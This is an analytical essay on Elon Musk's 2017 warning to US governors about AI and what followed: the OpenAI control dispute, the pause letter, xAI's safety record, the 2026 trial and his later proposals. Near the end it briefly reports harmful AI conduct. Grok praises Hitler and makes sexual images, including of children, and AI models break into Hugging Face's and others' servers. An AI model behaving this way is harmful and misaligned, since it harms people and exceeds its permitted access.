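On 12 July 2017, three days before the session, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, sent Musk a forecast. He wrote that within three years robotics "should be completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and there should be convincing chatbots. He thought there might be an "actual chance of waking up to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, his term for full human-level AI) in as little as four years.

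Musk told the governors that he had exposure to the most advanced AI, but he didn't say what he had seen. This email gives some idea of what he was hearing. It is an optimistic researcher's forecast and doesn't describe a dangerous machine that OpenAI was hiding. Convincing chatbots took five years and nobody has completely solved robotics, so Sutskever's dates were too early, as Musk's were for cars.

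The next day Musk met Greg Brockman. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said that the non-profit form had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that OpenAI should do what it needed to about computer chips. So Musk was helping OpenAI move faster two days before he told the governors that a regulator should make AI companies slow down.

In Providence, Musk said that regulation would not drive companies to China, but he did not mention the companies already there. Six days later he sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at a later date, which he marked with question marks. Musk had noticed the largest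 gap in his argument within a week of the speech, but his private response was to reorganise OpenAI. In September he wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, but he still did not say how an American regulator would deal with that competition.

On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. The same day, Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". That night he wrote to his colleagues that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the victory "the triggering event".

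The next step was a for-profit company, and they spent six weeks arguing over who would control it. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive, and that he said on one call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's own summary quotes this without the words "but this will change quickly". That is unfair to Musk, who went on to describe a board of perhaps 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

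Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their reply that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he was afraid of Demis Hassabis creating an AI dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough and would give OpenAI no more money until it committed to remaining a non-profit.

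Musk feared partly the AI and partly the people who would own it. In a 2016 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He said little about this to the governors. It might have mattered to them, because a regulator that made every company pause would have stopped Google, which he thought was far ahead of OpenAI.

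### Weapons, Tesla and Joe Rogan

In August 2017 Musk also signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. It came from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, who asked governments to prevent an arms race in such weapons. The organiser was Toby Walsh, who had called Musk's remarks to the governors alarmist a month earlier. In some ways the letter was a better request than Musk's in Providence, because it addressed a specific danger and went to a body already discussing it. But Musk did not make autonomous weapons, so he gave up little by signing.

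Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI. This was true but incomplete, since three weeks earlier he had told his colleagues by email that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only remedies he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won’t be the first to get to AGI* describes another email, in which he said he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and would try to build one through Tesla. Musk's plans worried at least one employee, who testified in 2026 that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

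In a September 2018 interview, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that nobody had listened to his warnings about AI. "I tried to convince people to slow down," he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. "This was futile." He said he worried less about AI than he used to, mostly because he had become more fatalistic.

He also told Rogan that he had talked about the danger of AI "at a meeting of all 50 governors", but only a little over 30 came to Providence. The mistake makes the failure look worse than it was, since it implies that every governor heard the warning and ignored it.

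Musk said the obvious first step for government was to set up a committee to gain insight into AI before making any rules. Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI less than four weeks earlier. Its focus on defence would hardly have satisfied him, but he did not mention the commission. His verdict was roughly right about regulation but too harsh on the governors, because he had never told them which government should act or what they could do themselves.

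### Asking for a pause while starting a company

In March 2023, after ChatGPT came out, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The proposal was close to the pause he had described to Sandoval.

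He was starting his own AI company, xAI, at the same time. It was registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, though people often say he founded it months after the letter because he announced it that July. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed the company when he signed. According to Lopatto and Robertson, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories.

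That answer is poor because the pause would have applied at once to OpenAI and perhaps soon to Google, but not to a new company with no model. xAI could have spent the six months catching up. Musk said in June 2023 that he hadn't thought anyone would actually agree to the pause, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023). If so, he can't have been counting on the pause either to help xAI or to make anyone safer.

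That September he joined other technology leaders at a private Senate forum on AI. Edgerton (2023) reports in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* that Musk told the senators AI could do great good or destroy civilization. Afterwards he told journalists that the industry needed a referee. At a British summit on AI safety in November, he again asked for a third party that could observe the leading companies and sound the alarm, much like the agency he had described to Ducey.

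His most useful intervention came in August 2024, when he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom later vetoed. He called it a "tough call" that would upset some people. OpenAI opposed the bill, which would have applied to the largest models of both OpenAI and Musk's own company, xAI. Musk also exaggerated an already impressive record, as he had with the 50 governors, by saying he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. His known public calls for it began in 2014.

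### In government

From January to May 2025, Musk led Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff across federal agencies. The role gave him power in the federal government, which he had lacked when he spoke in Providence. He does not seem to have used it to seek an AI regulator, and Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI the same day he set up the department.

In February 2025 newspapers reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, which could have eliminated much of the AI Safety Institute's staff. NIST dismissed far fewer people, and the institute survived under its new name. There is no public evidence that Musk singled it out. But the cuts also reached the federal agency for road safety, which lost several of its few specialists in self-driving cars while it was investigating Tesla's automated driving. Musk had complained in 2017 that government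 had no insight into AI, yet the department he led reduced the insight this agency had.

### How xAI has behaved

Although Musk fears that AI could end civilization, his company xAI has been less careful than its rivals. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released a more powerful version without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish, and it published one only in August. Axios noted during the trial that Grok had also made sexual images of real people without their consent and explicit images of children. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, gave xAI a D for safety twice in 2025, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both times.

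When Savitt asked Musk whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk smiled and said, "Why would it be a card?" Savitt meant the document in which a company describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. xAI also publishes such documents, which it calls model cards.

xAI has also opposed some state laws on AI. Savitt brought up its fight against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender*. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train their models on.

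This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Musk had asked the governors for protection against a catastrophe, and a person can want that while thinking a discrimination law is badly written. xAI made the same distinction in Europe in 2025, when it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code for AI companies and rejected the rest as harmful to innovation. The California lawsuit is harder to defend, because a summary of training data is a small part of the insight Musk had said government should have.

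### What the trial settled

Musk was the first witness when the trial began in Oakland in April 2026. He said he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that it could be smarter than any human as soon as the next year, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people who wanted to make money from it. He later acknowledged xAI was a for-profit company.

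*Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that, despite the risks he described, he was creating a company in "the exact same space". Sam Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was a defendant and had a strong motive to make Musk look power-hungry, but the 2017 emails support his testimony that Musk wanted control.

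Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding, so the case ended before jurors could consider the merits. Musk said he would appeal.

### From a regulator to rival companies

By July 2026 Musk was proposing something quite different from what he had asked of the governors. He told The Economist that the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks about safety and give one another a week or two to review new models before release, because "competitors can keep each other honest". Under his plan, government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a flagged problem. He doubted that officials without deep technical understanding could judge whether a model was ready, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review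 from rival labs*.

Rival companies have the experts to review each other's work and a motive to find faults in it. But in 2017 Musk had held up the FAA, a government regulator, as a model. His new plan is a bit like asking Airbus to certify Boeing's aircraft. Airbus would know what to look for, but it would also benefit from delaying approval. If both companies were in a hurry, each might go easy on the other.

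Musk had also become more cheerful. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he still worried about AI but advised people to look on the bright side. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, and people could be sad about it or "join the club". He recorded the interview just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, so he was not dismissing that incident.

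Less than two months later, on 12 September, Musk backed an AI slowdown. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Amodei published his call for one, Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Meanwhile, President Trump was blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

We can't tell from three words whether Musk wanted a regulator again or only agreed that companies should be more careful. A slowdown might also suit him, since a company that is behind may welcome a chance to catch up. In July he had called Anthropic "obviously" the leader in AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). But catching up can't be why Amodei, whose company was in front, had asked for the slowdown.

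### Was he sincere?

The charitable account is that Musk meant his warning and joined the race because no regulator stepped in. His own argument about the race between companies predicts that he would. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a similar account of the founding of OpenAI. He said Musk had lobbied for rules and met President Obama, "but the government was not stepping up", according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*.

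The order of events doesn't fit this very well. Musk co-founded OpenAI a year and a half before he spoke to the governors, so their failure to act can't have been his reason. Molo's version, with Obama in place of the governors, has a problem too. In June 2015, about a month after the meeting with Obama, Altman suggested holding back a public letter about AI regulation until their new laboratory was under way, when he thought more people would support it. He offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Musk may have thought the delay was good tactics, but he was not waiting to see whether government would act before he helped start an AI laboratory.

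Still, there is good evidence that Musk's fear was real. He expressed it in private emails he had no reason to think anyone would publish. He began warning about AI years before he had an AI company of his own to promote, and he supported SB 1047 even though it would have cost xAI money.

Savitt said that Musk's worries about safety seemed to sharpen whenever somebody else was in charge. The 2017 fight for control and the pause letter fit this account well, as does Musk's preference in 2026 for review by rivals, now that a regulator would have power over his own large AI company. But the account does not explain his support for SB 1047, and it would be true only if Musk had been pretending to his own colleagues in 2016.

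Musk could easily have been both sincere and self-interested. A man who is terrified of AI in other people's hands, and who trusts himself more than he trusts them, would warn the public, try to slow his rivals and demand control of the best laboratory, and Musk did all three. But even this generous account doesn't easily explain xAI's safety record. Competition might force a company to train bigger models, but it hardly forces it to publish its safety reports late or to stay out of the Frontier Model Forum, where six other large companies share information about threats. Publishing on time and joining the Forum would have required little effort from xAI.

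### How far a legislator should rely on him

None of this settles whether the warning was true, because a warning can be right or wrong whatever the speaker's motives. Whether AI could end civilization depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them.

Musk's motives do affect how much weight his warning deserves as evidence. Suppose a legislator starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe, the median researcher's 2016 figure for an extremely bad outcome. If Musk was twice as likely to give his warning if the danger was real as if it wasn't, hearing it should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. If he would have given the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 5%. It should fall below 5% only if his bad motives somehow made him more likely to warn people when there was no danger than when there was.

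Sincerity alone therefore doesn't make a warning informative. Someone who honestly worries about AI whatever the evidence is no more informative than someone who is selling something. A legislator needs to know whether Musk would have kept quiet if the AI he had seen had been harmless, and the emails don't show that.

Anyone could check Musk's argument in Providence except for his claim that he had seen the most advanced AI and that it was frightening, which the governors had to take on trust. By 2026 legislators needed his testimony much less than the governors had, because they could also read what several companies had disclosed about their own systems breaking into other people's computers.

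Musk's advice about who should regulate AI deserves more suspicion than his account of the danger, because his interests there have changed most since 2017. A legislator who hears him recommend that rival companies review each other's models could reasonably ask whether xAI would let OpenAI delay a release of Grok.
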